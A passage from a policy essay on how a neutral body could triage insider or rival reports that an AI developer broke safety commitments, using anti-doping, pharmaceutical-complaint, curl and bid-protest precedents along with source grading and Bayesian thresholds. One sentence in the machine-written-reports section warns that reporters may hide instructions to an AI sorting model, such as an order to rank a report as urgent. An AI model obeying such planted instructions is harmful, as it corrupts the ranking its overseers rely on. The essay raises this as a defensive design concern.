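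WADA emphasised the two main findings. Its director general, Olivier Niggli, said Cottier had confirmed that there was no bias and that the decision was reasonable, but accepted that there were "lessons to be learned", according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*. Tygart said the report validated USADA's concerns.

USADA's *Shortcomings of Cottier Report* objected that the questions were too narrow and that Cottier had chosen not to interview the staff who made the decision. It also listed information that his report didn't mention, including a September 2020 tip about swimmers, some of whom were among the 23, and intelligence that reached WADA in the summer of 2021. USADA says Cottier never contacted it, so he didn't hear its side of a disagreement about whether it had followed up its 2023 tip.

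USADA's scientific argument is weaker as proof of doping. Cottier's drug expert wrote that the test results alone couldn't rule out deliberate use in the weeks before the competition, but that doesn't make doping likely. Cottier also relied on traces of the drug in the hotel kitchen and on how unlikely it seemed that swimmers from seven clubs had taken the same doses at the same time. USADA replied that an organised doping programme would explain the coincidence.

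WADA had picked Cottier, written his questions and supplied most of his evidence, so his report was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted WADA, even though he may well have been right on both questions. An AI regime should settle in advance who investigates complaints about the triage body. The founding agreement could name an outside institution, such as a court or an arbitration centre, to choose the investigator. The accuser should be able to propose questions, and the investigator should interview both the accuser and the staff involved.

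The identity custodian described earlier could help investigators identify missing tips by keeping its own dated list of the reports it forwarded, which they could compare with the triage body's files. Cottier had no such list to check for the September 2020 tip. Staff should also record their reasons whenever they close a report. WADA's executive committee took a step in this direction in December 2024, when it approved recommendations on a new filing system and a framework for triage by its investigators (WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024)).

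### Possible hosts for AI

No existing organisation meets all these requirements for AI. The table compares four kinds of existing host with a new body that developers would create together.

| Host | Powers | Independence | Expertise | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the European Commission can fine model developers since August 2026 | Public money, but part of the European Commission | Technical staff and an outside scientific panel | No developer pays it, but the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry |
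| Government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with developers; no power to fine | Public money, but answers to ministers | Strong on testing dangerous capabilities | Its government seeks developers' investment |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Only what its members grant | Members fund and govern it | Can draw on members' own specialists | Depends on the companies it would judge |
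| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Only what a contract grants | Separate from developers, but needs them for access | Strong on testing models | Needs continued cooperation from developers |
| New joint body | Whatever the founding agreement grants | Depends on its funding and appointments | Has to recruit | Developers pay, through a fixed levy |

A regulator is the only host that can force A to hand over its logs, but it can't enforce a purely private promise between A and B.

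Government institutes know how to test models, but they aren't neutral between countries and are sometimes close to companies. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tasked it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its own institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. It reached an agreement with OpenAI that July. A Chinese developer would have further reason for doubt after the September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies sided with the American companies on distillation.

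The Frontier Model Forum already gives rivals a way to exchange sensitive information. In March 2025, it announced that its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members have a common interest in stopping these dangers, but if one were accused of cheating the others, the Forum's staff would have to investigate their own funders.

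An industry body might spend most of its time on complaints from competitors, judging by Canadian drug advertising. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* found that competitors had made 40 of 47 complaints under two codes over ten years. It takes this as a sign that such codes exist mainly to keep competition fair and do less to improve companies' ethics. The two aims overlap more in AI safety, because a developer that skips tests both gains an advantage and endangers the public. But rivals have little reason to report a danger they all share.

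METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the right skills for triage, but its work also shows a problem with giving evaluators this role. Its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 notes that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. That may be a reasonable condition for better access in an evaluation, but in triage it would give the accused company a say over how the decision is worded.

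A new joint body looks like the best host, if it can refer cases to regulators and hire evaluators as advisers. It could deal with private promises as well as legal duties, and its founders could write the funding and appointment rules from scratch. Its main weakness is that A could still refuse to cooperate. The founding agreement would need to make refusal a breach in itself, with a penalty taken from money A has deposited in advance.

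### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

A triage body would hold companies' test results, release plans and access records, which their competitors would want to see. A company might even file a report just to find out what a competitor is working on. Staff should therefore share much less with the company that filed the report than they collect from the company it accuses.

Suppose A's records show that 40 engineers used a coding model from 6 to 11 March and that A finished its biology tests on 12 March. The team on the case needs all of this, but B needs only a summary, such as "A used one model internally before completing the required tests." The number of engineers, the type of model and the dates would reveal information about A's plans without helping B understand the decision. Someone who hasn't worked on the case should read each summary before it goes out, because people who know the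 full story often miss what a stray detail reveals.

If B complains as a company and wants to challenge a dismissal, it may need to see more. American courts often let a company's outside lawyers read a rival's documents on condition that they don't show them to their client. The triage body could do the same in a supervised reading room. The lawyers should work for an outside firm, since B's own lawyers may also advise on its products. They should agree not to advise B on competing products for a fixed period. They may also need a technical expert who is under the same restrictions. This protection is imperfect because lawyers can't forget what they have read.

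Only staff assigned to a case should be able to open its files. The system should record who opened each document and when, and someone outside the team should review those records regularly. Access logs can expose a staff member who browses a company's files without a reason, but they offer no protection when someone who had a good reason to read the files later takes a job at a competitor.

Barring staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave might solve this, but California, where many developers are based, doesn't enforce most such agreements. The body could instead require long notice periods, keep paying staff during them and cut off their access to files on the first day. Developers could also promise not to recruit anyone who had handled a competitor's case in the past year, though they should check with competition lawyers first, because agreements not to hire can be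 illegal.

### Who should handle the case of A and B

The joint body should receive the report from B's employee through the identity custodian. If A's published framework contained the promise, the body should also refer the case to California's Attorney General without naming the employee.

Suppose the body has eight technical staff. One left Developer A eighteen months ago, another owns shares in Developer B, and a third is discussing a job with Developer C. All three should step aside. The third has no link to A or B, but C gains if A has to pause its model. Of the remaining five, one prepares the case, two decide whether to close, hold, refer or investigate it, and two stay in reserve. Anyone who advised the employee before the report arrived should also stay out of the decision.

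An evaluator that ran some of A's dangerous-capability tests can't be an adviser either, because the case may depend on whether its own work was complete. It can still be a witness, and its records of when it received the model and finished each test could be some of the best evidence. If the two deciders dismiss the report, the file should go to the referee even if the employee never asks for a review.

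## Sorting and grading incoming reports

Even staff with no stake in the outcome need a procedure for the first days after a report arrives. WADA's *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides one for anti-doping. As a precedent from sport, it provides no evidence about AI developers.

The standard distinguishes raw information from intelligence. Raw information is anything nobody has verified or evaluated, whether it comes from an anonymous tip, a phone call or a newspaper. It becomes intelligence once someone has analysed it and worked out what it means. The distinction guards against a common mistake, in which a rumour passes between several people and each assumes someone earlier checked it. A triage body could label every report "raw" until staff have graded it, and require anyone who passes it on before then to keep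 the label.

An anti-doping organisation must investigate when it has "reasonable cause", meaning a "credible and justifiable basis" for believing that someone may have broken the rules. This takes more than a hunch but less than conclusive proof. WADA also wants organisations to follow up raw information that could lead to evidence, which seems to mean investigating before they have reasonable cause. The two rules are consistent if small steps don't count as an investigation. In the case of A and B, staff wouldn't need reasonable cause to question the employee or search records they already held, but they would need it to demand records from A outside a routine check.

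### The first three days

The International Testing Agency normally acknowledges a report in writing within three days if the reporter has left a way to reply, which is a sensible target for a triage body too. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws in a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen the report. If the team later rejects the report, it explains why. A triage body's first message should also ask the reporter not to look for more evidence, because an insider who searches A's systems might break the law and would leave a trail in logs that A controls.

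Next, staff check whether the report is within their remit. This check removes a lot of work at the UK drug industry's PMCPA, which closed 143 of its 262 complaints in 2025 without asking a drug company to respond. Seventy of those 143 weren't about a drug company. That year the PMCPA added a tool to its website to direct people to the right regulator. Only four complaints that weren't about a drug company arrived in the last quarter, down from an average of 22 in the earlier quarters. The PMCPA thinks the tool may explain part of the drop, along with other regulators' action on the promotion of weight-loss medicines. An AI triage body could put similar questions before its reporting form, but it shouldn't expect an engineer to know which commitment applies, so staff would have to settle the harder cases.

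Urgency depends mainly on whether anyone is still using the untested model, how many people can access it and which tests are missing. If B's employee writes on 8 March about a model that A's staff are using that week, the triage body has hours to act. If the same report arrives on 20 March, after A has finished the tests, the breach still happened, but the report is no longer urgent.

Staff should judge urgency themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has found that reporters almost never understate a problem. His team could quickly place over 90 per cent of recent submissions below the two highest of its four severity levels (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). But people who report software flaws often want credit for a serious find, whereas a nervous insider at A may play down a breach or may not know that the missing test was the important one. Staff should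 therefore not leave a report until next week because its tone is modest.

Preserving evidence is harder, because WADA tells organisations to gather and preserve everything relevant as soon as possible, but an order to keep one week's logs would tip A off. The developers' founding agreement could avoid this by requiring each developer to keep access logs and test records for two years and to send the triage body a daily hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. The triage body couldn't read A's logs from the hashes, but it could later tell whether A had altered the logs.

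Hashes don't help if A never logged the activity or wrote a false entry at the time. Under the WADA standard, an athlete who destroys evidence can face a separate tampering charge, and the founding agreement could treat missing logs the same way.

Staff also need to preserve the reporter's evidence. They should ask for original files rather than screenshots, because originals often include creation and edit times.

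### Grading the source and the information separately

WADA suggests judging reliability by the nature of the source, the circumstances in which they gave the information, and whether anything supports it. These are the right criteria, but combining them into one score will cause problems with reports from rivals. A dishonest competitor with genuine documents and an honest bystander with a vague rumour could both get a middling grade, although the first report needs a quick look at the documents and the second may need no follow-up.

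Intelligence officers at the British Admiralty dealt with this problem during the Second World War by giving each piece of information two grades. NATO still uses their system.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
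| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Suppose B pays an insider at A, and the insider, who has lied to the triage body before, sends access logs that match the hash A deposited that day. Staff can grade this E1, because they can rely on the logs without having to believe anything the insider says.

People find it hard to grade a source and its information separately. Research from the 1960s and 1970s found that assessors mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and seemed to use their opinion of the source to judge the information. If triage staff did this, a rival's genuine documents would get a poor grade because of who sent them. The division of labour proposed earlier for declarations of interest would help, because the person grading the documents would have no source grade to copy.

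The people who read the grades are inconsistent too. In a 1975 test, US Army captains interpreted the same codes in two different tasks, and in a third of cases their answers conflicted or were ambiguous. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked intelligence analysts to judge twice how likely information with a given code was to be accurate. The analysts were more consistent when the code's two grades matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. This would be a problem for a triage body, which needs the clashing codes most.

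However, the finding rests on only 57 analysts and one way of measuring disagreement. That measure tended to give smaller errors when ratings were close to 0 or 100, which is where ratings of matching codes usually fall. Later experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public used a different measure. In these, partly clashing codes such as A3 produced the most consistent answers, and fully clashing codes did no worse than matching ones. Applying the new measure to the 2023 data also removed the original effect. But the new measure slightly penalises extreme ratings, so it may have overcorrected. It is still unclear whether clashing codes confuse people.

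When the 74 analysts rated how "trustworthy" a piece of information was, they gave more weight to its source than to the information itself. When they rated how likely it was to be accurate, they didn't favour the source, and in one comparison out of three they favoured the information. The triage form should therefore ask "How likely is this document to be accurate?" and avoid the word "trust".

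The source scale needs a bigger change. The letters describe a source's record, so a new source gets an F. Intelligence services deal with some informants for years, but most people who report an AI developer will do so once, and a scale on which nearly everyone gets an F is no help. A triage body could grade what the source was in a position to know:

- **Direct:** the source saw the event or the records.
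- **Second-hand:** the source heard about it from someone who did.
- **Outside:** the source worked it out from public material.

The number scale can stay as it is. The reporter's motives shouldn't lower either grade.

Staff should also merge overlapping reports before anyone grades them. People using the analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known technique for weighing evidence, tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious increased this tendency. A note reminding the grader that the employee got the story from the friend at A may therefore not be enough. Giving the grader one combined account would be safer.

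### Checks for claims about AI models

Claims about AI models go wrong in some predictable ways, and staff can check for most of them without contacting the accused.

The screener first establishes whether the source could have known what they allege. For example, a tester at company A sees test schedules, but a salesperson there probably doesn't. If the source heard the story from someone else, the screener checks whether that person could have known.

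Staff need to know which model and version the report is about, because a developer may use several versions at once and keep training some of them. For example, the developer might have tested one version in February and let its engineers use a slightly later one in March. The dispute would then be about whether the February tests still count for the later version. A report that gives the model's internal name and version is therefore more useful than one that refers to "the new model".

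Dates are easy to check, and checking them catches real errors, such as those in the US agencies' advisory on distillation. Screeners shouldn't reject a report over one wrong date, since honest people misremember dates, but they should ask about it.

Staff can also misread usage logs. Testing a model requires running it, so even if A is innocent, its logs would show people using the model before the tests ended. The employee's claim describes a breach only if those people were doing something other than testing, so staff need to find out who they were and what they were working on.

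It also helps to ask what records would exist if the claim were true. If 40 engineers used a model for six days, there should be thousands of log entries, a computing bill and probably a message telling them how to get access. If all of these are missing, the claim is almost certainly wrong. One researcher who ran a private copy over a weekend might leave very few records, so missing records would be much weaker evidence against that claim.

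Finally, staff should separate public details from private ones. Anyone can write an impressive report from A's framework and release notes, and an AI model can do it in minutes. A correct detail that was never public, such as an unreleased model's internal name, suggests that the story came from inside A, but doesn't establish that it is true, because an insider can include accurate details in a false story.

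Some reports will contain invented evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines an AI-written report to curl in which the faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen and the debugging record was made up. Stenberg could establish this because curl's code is public. Triage staff can't inspect A in the same way, but they could compare the logs in a report with genuine ones that routine checks would have given them, and a forger at B is unlikely to know how A formats its logs.

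### Asking questions and recording a decision

When a report has too little detail to classify, the International Testing Agency asks the reporter for more information. A triage body has to be more careful about how it asks, because B could learn about A from the questions. If staff ask whether the employee means the coding model or the biology model, they have told a competitor that A has both. Asking "Which model do you mean?" reveals nothing about A and doesn't suggest an answer to the employee.

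WADA expects investigators to look for evidence that there is no case to answer as well as evidence that there is one. During triage, that means asking the employee if there could be an innocent explanation. For example, the friend may have mentioned that the engineers were helping with the tests.

Staff then close the report, hold it, refer it or investigate. Under the new standard, anti-doping organisations must document their decision whether or not they proceed. This would have helped in the Chinese swimmers' case, where WADA wrote no formal explanation. The triage body would usually need only half a page to record the alleged breach, the two grades, the records that would settle the allegation and the reason for the decision.

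Holding a report is the easiest decision to abuse, because a report can stay on hold until everyone forgets it. In anti-doping, if an organisation misses a reasonable deadline for deciding whether to bring a case, WADA can treat the delay as a finding that nobody broke the rules and appeal against it. A triage body could similarly treat any report on hold for more than 60 days as dismissed, which would send it to the outside referee.

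The Testing Agency archives reports that are malicious, abusive or otherwise of no value, and may keep others in its database in case they become useful. A vague tip about A can make sense a year later when a second one arrives. But A can fairly object to a file of unproven accusations that keeps growing, so the triage body should delete held reports after a fixed period unless new information has linked them to an open case.

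### Minor, repeated and old reports

Article 11 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets member states allow their authorities to close two kinds of report. The first is a report of a breach that the authority has assessed and found to be clearly minor. The authority must give the reporter its reasons, and the reporter keeps their legal protection. The second is a repetitive report that adds no meaningful new information to an earlier one.

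The second shortcut applies only if the authority has closed the earlier report. If B's employee writes again while the first report is open, staff should add the message to the file. If the employee repeats the story after the case is closed, staff can close the new report quickly. A report from the friend, who was there, would count as new information even if it described the same six days.

The PMCPA also deals with overlap by merging or delaying complaints. It dropped two complaints from 2024 because they closely resembled another case, and it now groups similar cases so that people with the right expertise can handle them. Its August 2026 proposals would also let the manager who prepares a case strike out duplicate charges, since some complainants cite the same clause several times over one piece of material. The consultation gives the PMCPA's most serious clause as an example. When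 a triage body merges reports, it should keep each original with its date. Otherwise, nobody can later work out who knew what first, or whether one report copied another.

Repeat complainants are a smaller problem than they seem. Four people sent 29 of the PMCPA's complaints in 2025, or 11 per cent of the total, while people who complained only once sent 125. Banning those four would have saved some work, but most of the complaints would still have needed sorting.

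A time limit would save even less. Since June 2025, the PMCPA has been piloting a rule against taking up complaints about activities or materials last used more than two years ago, or six months ago for social media. It makes exceptions in special circumstances, such as a risk to patients. By August 2026, the rule had stopped only three complaints. When one complainant challenged the decision, the independent referee upheld it. Nobody knows how many people the rule has discouraged from complaining.

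The limit suits advertisements, which are public from the first day. It would work badly for secret internal use, because an insider may not feel safe reporting until they have left A, and two years could easily have passed by then. The exception for safety would also cover nearly every allegation about dangerous-capability tests. If developers want a time limit, it could start when A stops using the model and anything A has built from it. The PMCPA sends the complaints it stops to the company so that the company can correct any problem, but a triage body shouldn't do the same if the report could identify an insider.

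### Machine-written reports

AI has made it easy to write a plausible accusation, and the curl project has received more of these than most. During 2025 and early 2026, reports of invented flaws swamped the project, which paid rewards for real ones. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

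The problem had changed by the time curl returned to its old reporting platform in March. Reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) also mentions duplicates too detailed for a human to have written. By October, invented reports had practically disappeared. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI and that they were typically accurate.

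Accurate reports take longer to deal with than nonsense. Each one takes curl's volunteers and staff hours or days, and for a while in October about ten arrived per day. The project had already refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, as Stenberg announced in *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since late October, it has asked people to post less serious ones in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Neither solution would work for a triage body. It can't publish unchecked accusations against A, and a developer could take advantage of a month without intake to skip a test.

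The best guide to what a rival's AI system might produce is a batch of 45 "vulnerabilities" that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl on 5 November, at the project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases, but in 36 of those it misclassified an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. The team had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which explains some of the misclassifications. The wrong report was the most alarming, because following its advice would have introduced the flaw it described.

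B could run a similar system on A's framework, release notes and job advertisements and find dozens of real discrepancies, most of them trivial. If the triage body has eight technical staff, and each report takes half a day from the person who prepares it and from each of the two deciders, it can handle about five reports a day with no other work. If ten arrived each day, the employee's report would be stuck in a backlog of mostly trivial complaints.

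Fabricated claims may also persist longer here than they did at curl. An AI tool can run curl's code and find that its claim is false before anyone submits it, but it can't check A's access logs. A false claim about internal use would therefore look as credible to the triage body as a true one.

### Fees, limits and automatic sorting

A filing fee is the worst remedy available. If delaying A by a week is worth millions to B, a $10,000 fee won't deter B, but it would stop almost any employee from filing. Removing rewards is gentler, and invented reports to curl did decline after it stopped paying for reports. However, AI tools were improving over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

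Limits on open cases are more promising. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes that a contributor can have open at once to two, so that people would finish one properly before sending the next. The rule applies whether or not they use AI (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). A triage body could allow each company two open reports, including any it files through employees, and exempt urgent ones. B would then have to choose its two best complaints, which it should be doing anyway. Among individuals, the limit would only work for people who report through the identity custodian. Reports in the anonymous inbox would have to wait behind the others unless they were urgent or contained a private detail that staff could check.

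A length limit would help too. The curl project asks people to explain problems briefly and in their own words, because AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. One page giving the model, the dates, the source and the alleged breach is enough for triage, and the reporter can attach the rest.

AI is also well suited to sorting tasks such as finding duplicates, pulling out names and dates, and comparing them with public release dates. It shouldn't close reports or set their final grade. The scanner's 36 exaggerated reports suggest that current systems still struggle to distinguish serious faults from other faults, and that batch doesn't show how many serious faults the scanner missed. Staff could test a sorting system by reading a random sample of the reports it ranked lowest.

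The triage body should run any AI model it uses on its own computers, because sending reports about A to a model that A or B operates would give the accused or the accuser a chance to read them. Reporters may hide instructions to the model in their text, such as an order to rank the report as urgent, which is another reason to keep a person in charge of the ranking.

### Grading the report about Developer A

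Suppose the report from B's employee arrives through the custodian on 20 March. The employee writes that A's engineers used a new model from 6 to 11 March, gives its internal name, and adds that A didn't finish its biology tests until the 12th. The information comes from the friend at A, and there are no documents.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | A promised to finish the tests before any internal use |
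| Urgency | Moderate, if A really finished the tests on 12 March |
| Access | The employee had none; the friend was one of the dozen people who knew about the tests |
| Model | The internal name matches a test schedule from an earlier routine check and was never public |
| Dates | Consistent with that schedule |
| Innocent explanation | The engineers may have been running the tests |
| Records | Access logs, computing bills and messages should exist |

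Under the Admiralty system, this report is graded F3 because the source is new and the story is possibly true. On the adapted scale, it is graded second-hand and 3. The correct internal name makes it likely that the story started inside A, but doesn't raise the 3 to a 2, because the name would be the same if the engineers had only been testing.

Staff therefore send one question through the custodian, asking what the engineers were using the model for. The employee asks the friend and replies that the engineers were writing ordinary product code. This is still hearsay, but it describes a breach, it comes from someone in a position to know, and it can be checked against A's logs. The two deciders record that they have reasonable cause and request A's logs in the same form as in a routine check.

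If the employee had known neither the model nor the dates, staff would have held the report and waited for more specific information. If the friend now files as well, staff will add the account to the same file and change the source grade from second-hand to direct. The 3 will stay until a record supports the account.

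## Setting corroboration thresholds

The triage body needs several corroboration thresholds, each setting how much independent support an allegation needs before staff may take a particular step. The thresholds should rise with the damage that the step would do to an innocent company. For example, a report that staff have graded second-hand and possibly true may be strong enough to justify asking Developer A for its logs, but far too weak to justify stating publicly that A broke its promise.

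### Deriving a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Staff can go wrong in two ways at every step. If they take the step and A has done nothing wrong, the loss is L_wrong. If they hold back and A did break its promise, the loss is L_miss. Call the probability of a breach p. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong, and holding back has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Staff should act when holding back would cost more:

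p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_wrong

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

The table applies this rule with invented losses. A missed breach costs 20 units at every step.

| Step | Loss if A is innocent | Probability of a breach needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request logs in the same form as a routine check | 1 | 1/21, about 5% |
| Question A's staff and search further records | 10 | 10/30, about 33% |
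| Publish a finding that A broke its promise | 180 | 180/200, or 90% |

A request for logs takes some of A's staff time. Interviews disrupt a team and start gossip. If a finding is published, A can lose customers who won't come back after a correction. The lowest threshold is a rough numerical version of the "reasonable cause" that anti-doping investigators need.

The thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the losses, so the developers don't have to price a breach in dollars. They only have to agree on how much worse one error is than another, for example that wrongly naming an innocent company is nine times as bad as missing a guilty one. They should settle this in the founding agreement, before any of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

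A request for logs helps only if the logs would reveal the breach. If they would reveal it half the time, not requesting them loses 10 units instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The thresholds also need adjusting for very dangerous models. Suppose A skipped a test for help with biological weapons, and a missed breach would cause 200 units of harm. The three thresholds fall to 0.5, 5 and 47 per cent. Looking at logs and questioning people on thinner evidence makes sense when more is at stake. But at 47 per cent, the triage body could publish a finding that was more likely to be false than true, and publishing doesn't make an untested model safer. The threshold for publishing therefore needs a fixed minimum, such as 90 per cent. In an emergency, staff could ask A to restrict access to the model for a few days while they check the logs.

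### Updating the probability as reports arrive

Staff can use Bayes' rule to work out how far each report should move their estimate. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach. Staff multiply their starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if a breach had occurred than if it had not. The numbers in this example are invented.

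Suppose the chance of a breach by A was 5 per cent before anyone reported it, half the figure in the earlier example. The odds before the report are 5/95, or 0.053. The report from Developer B's employee is five times as likely if the breach happened as if it didn't, so it raises the odds to about 0.26 and the probability to about 21 per cent. That is high enough to request A's logs but not to question A's engineers.

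Suppose a tester at A, who has never dealt with B or with the employee's friend, reports the same six days of use. The tester saw it happen and has little to gain, so the ratio is 20. The odds rise to 5.3 and the probability to about 84 per cent. Staff can question A's engineers but can't yet publish.

If a manager at B had instead persuaded a colleague to send a second report, that report would add very little evidence. Once B has decided to build a case, it might find a second reporter 88 per cent of the time after a real breach and 80 per cent of the time without one. The ratio is then 0.88/0.80, or 1.1, and the probability rises only from 21 to 22 per cent. Staff who mistook the colleague for a separate source with a ratio of 5 would calculate 57 per cent and start interviewing people based on a single source.

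The friend at A falls somewhere in between. The employee's report only repeats what the friend said, so if the friend also files a report, staff should replace the ratio of 5 with a ratio for the friend's own account instead of multiplying the two. Even with a ratio of 20, which is generous given the job offer from B, the probability would be 51 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if staff multiplied the ratios.

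| Chance of a breach before any report | After the rival's report | After a second report that the rival prompted | After an independent insider's report instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 22% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% | 38% | 92% |
| 20% | 56% | 58% | 96% |

With a starting figure of 10 per cent, an uncorroborated report from a rival is enough to justify interviews. Staff who already distrust A could reach almost any rung by choosing a high enough figure, so every member of the regime should start from the same one. Ideally, it would be the share of routine checks that find a breach. But five developers with an average of one routine check per quarter between them would need 25 years to produce 100 checks, so the figure will be a judgement for a long time. A starting figure of 5 per cent is just above the threshold for requesting logs even before any report arrives,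 which is another argument for routine checks.

The ratios are guesses too, so staff can try a low and a high value. If the ratio for the employee's report is between 2 and 10, the probability is between about 10 and 34 per cent. Requesting the logs is justified across that whole range, but interviews are justified only at the very top. For a published finding, the low estimate should be above the threshold.

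Testimony will rarely raise the probability of a breach to 90 per cent. The employee's report brings it to 21 per cent, and the independent tester's account would then need a likelihood ratio of about 34 to reach 90. Access logs could get there easily. If the logs match the hash that A deposited and show engineers writing product code, and staff judge this 500 times more likely with a breach than without one, the probability rises from 21 to 99 per cent. Logs can also clear A. If they are complete, show no such use, and would look that way 50 times more often without a breach than with one, even a probability of 84 per cent falls to about 10.

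### How often competitors are right in US bid protests

Public procurement provides figures on accusations by rivals, though they are a precedent and not evidence about AI developers. When a US agency awards a contract, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog. The protester must be an actual or would-be bidder, so the accuser is always a competitor for the contract.

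GAO's regulations require protesters to state their legal and factual grounds in detail. In its decisions, GAO looks for credible allegations, backed by evidence, that would probably establish a violation if nobody contradicted them. Protesters don't have to prove their case at this point, but GAO can dismiss a protest that offers only suspicion.

An AI regime should copy the test of whether the allegation, if true, would be a breach. Requiring evidence at the outset suits bidders better than it would suit B's employee, who has no documents. A losing bidder knows what it offered, and the agency often explains why it lost. A specific account that staff can check against A's logs should be enough to pass the lowest threshold.

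Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) reproduces GAO's figures. In fiscal 2025, companies filed 1,688 protests. GAO closed 1,737, ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld 53. How often the competitors were right depends on what one counts:

| Measure, fiscal 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Upheld protests as a share of all closed cases | 3% |
| Upheld protests as a share of rulings on the merits (GAO's "sustain rate") | 14% |
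| Cases in which the protester got some relief (GAO's "effectiveness rate") | 52% |

Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* explains that the effectiveness rate is much higher because it includes cases in which the agency voluntarily corrected something before GAO ruled. On the ladder above, 3 per cent would not justify even a request for logs, 14 per cent would justify that request, and 52 per cent would justify interviews.

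None of the three figures is a true substantiation rate. The sustain rate leaves out cases where the agency gave in early, which probably include some of the strongest. The effectiveness rate includes cases where the agency may have broken no rule and given in to save time. The share of justified protests probably lies between 3 and 52 per cent, and even a fairly pessimistic guess of 10 per cent would be high enough to make checking the records worthwhile.

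Counts of upheld protests can also mislead. In fiscal 2023, the number rose from 59 to 188, and the sustain rate reached 31 per cent. Jenner & Block attribute that year's rise in filings to one large procurement that drew many protests. It probably explains much of the rise in upheld protests too, in which case many of the 188 rulings were about the same purchase.

To deter weak bid protests, Congress included a "loser pays" rule in the defence authorization act for 2026, under which some companies whose protests fail would owe a penalty. Three lawyers from Covington & Burling reply in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests. Their firm advises contractors, so they have an interest, but the 39 per cent fall in filings since 2016 supports them. However, Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest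 Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the latest drop, of 6 per cent, mainly to agencies awarding fewer contracts, so that drop doesn't show that protesters have become more careful.

Losing is a poor test of whether a protest was frivolous. GAO rejected 327 of the 380 protests it ruled on in fiscal 2025, and many of those companies presumably had an arguable point. A "loser pays" rule would be even harsher in the case of A and B, because A holds the evidence and B's employee can't know in advance what it contains.

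A better way to discourage weak reports is to make sure that filing one achieves nothing by itself. In procurement, a protest filed in time normally stops the contract from going ahead until GAO decides, so a company that already holds the work can gain from the delay even if it loses the protest. An AI regime should never pause A's model just because someone files a report. But it could usefully copy GAO's 100-day deadline for decisions. GAO reported in November 2026 that it had met this deadline for every protest in fiscal 2026, after extensions for a government shutdown, and that agencies had fully implemented all its recommendations.

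### Testing whether two reports are independent

A second report corroborates the first only if it would have been much less likely to arrive without a breach than with one, even given that someone had filed the first. Reports from sincere people can fail this test if they all heard the story from the same friend. Staff can look for four kinds of connection between sources.

If two or more reporters send the same test schedule, staff should count it as one document. The schedule alone doesn't show that the reporters worked together, since A may have sent it to the whole team. Identical cropping, highlighting or export times would suggest that one copy passed between them.

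The declarations of interest show whether the same company is paying both reporters or the same lawyer represents both. Staff should also ask who paid for any technical analysis the reports rely on.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Two honest witnesses will both give the model's real internal name, but they are unlikely to misspell it in the same way or give the same wrong date. Matching phrases used to be a good sign of copying, but AI tools can now rewrite a report in any style, so staff should also compare which facts each report includes, their order, and what both leave out.

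Before telling a reporter that anyone else has reported the event, staff should ask the reporter whom they have discussed it with and when. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) suggest looking at the opportunity to collude as well. Two accusers who attended a university at different times and live in different cities are less likely to have colluded.

Staff need to apply the last test with some restraint, because the field is small and its researchers tend to know each other. If staff ruled out every witness who knew another, they would have no independent witnesses left. It matters more whether the two people discussed the six days in question with each other before writing to the triage body.

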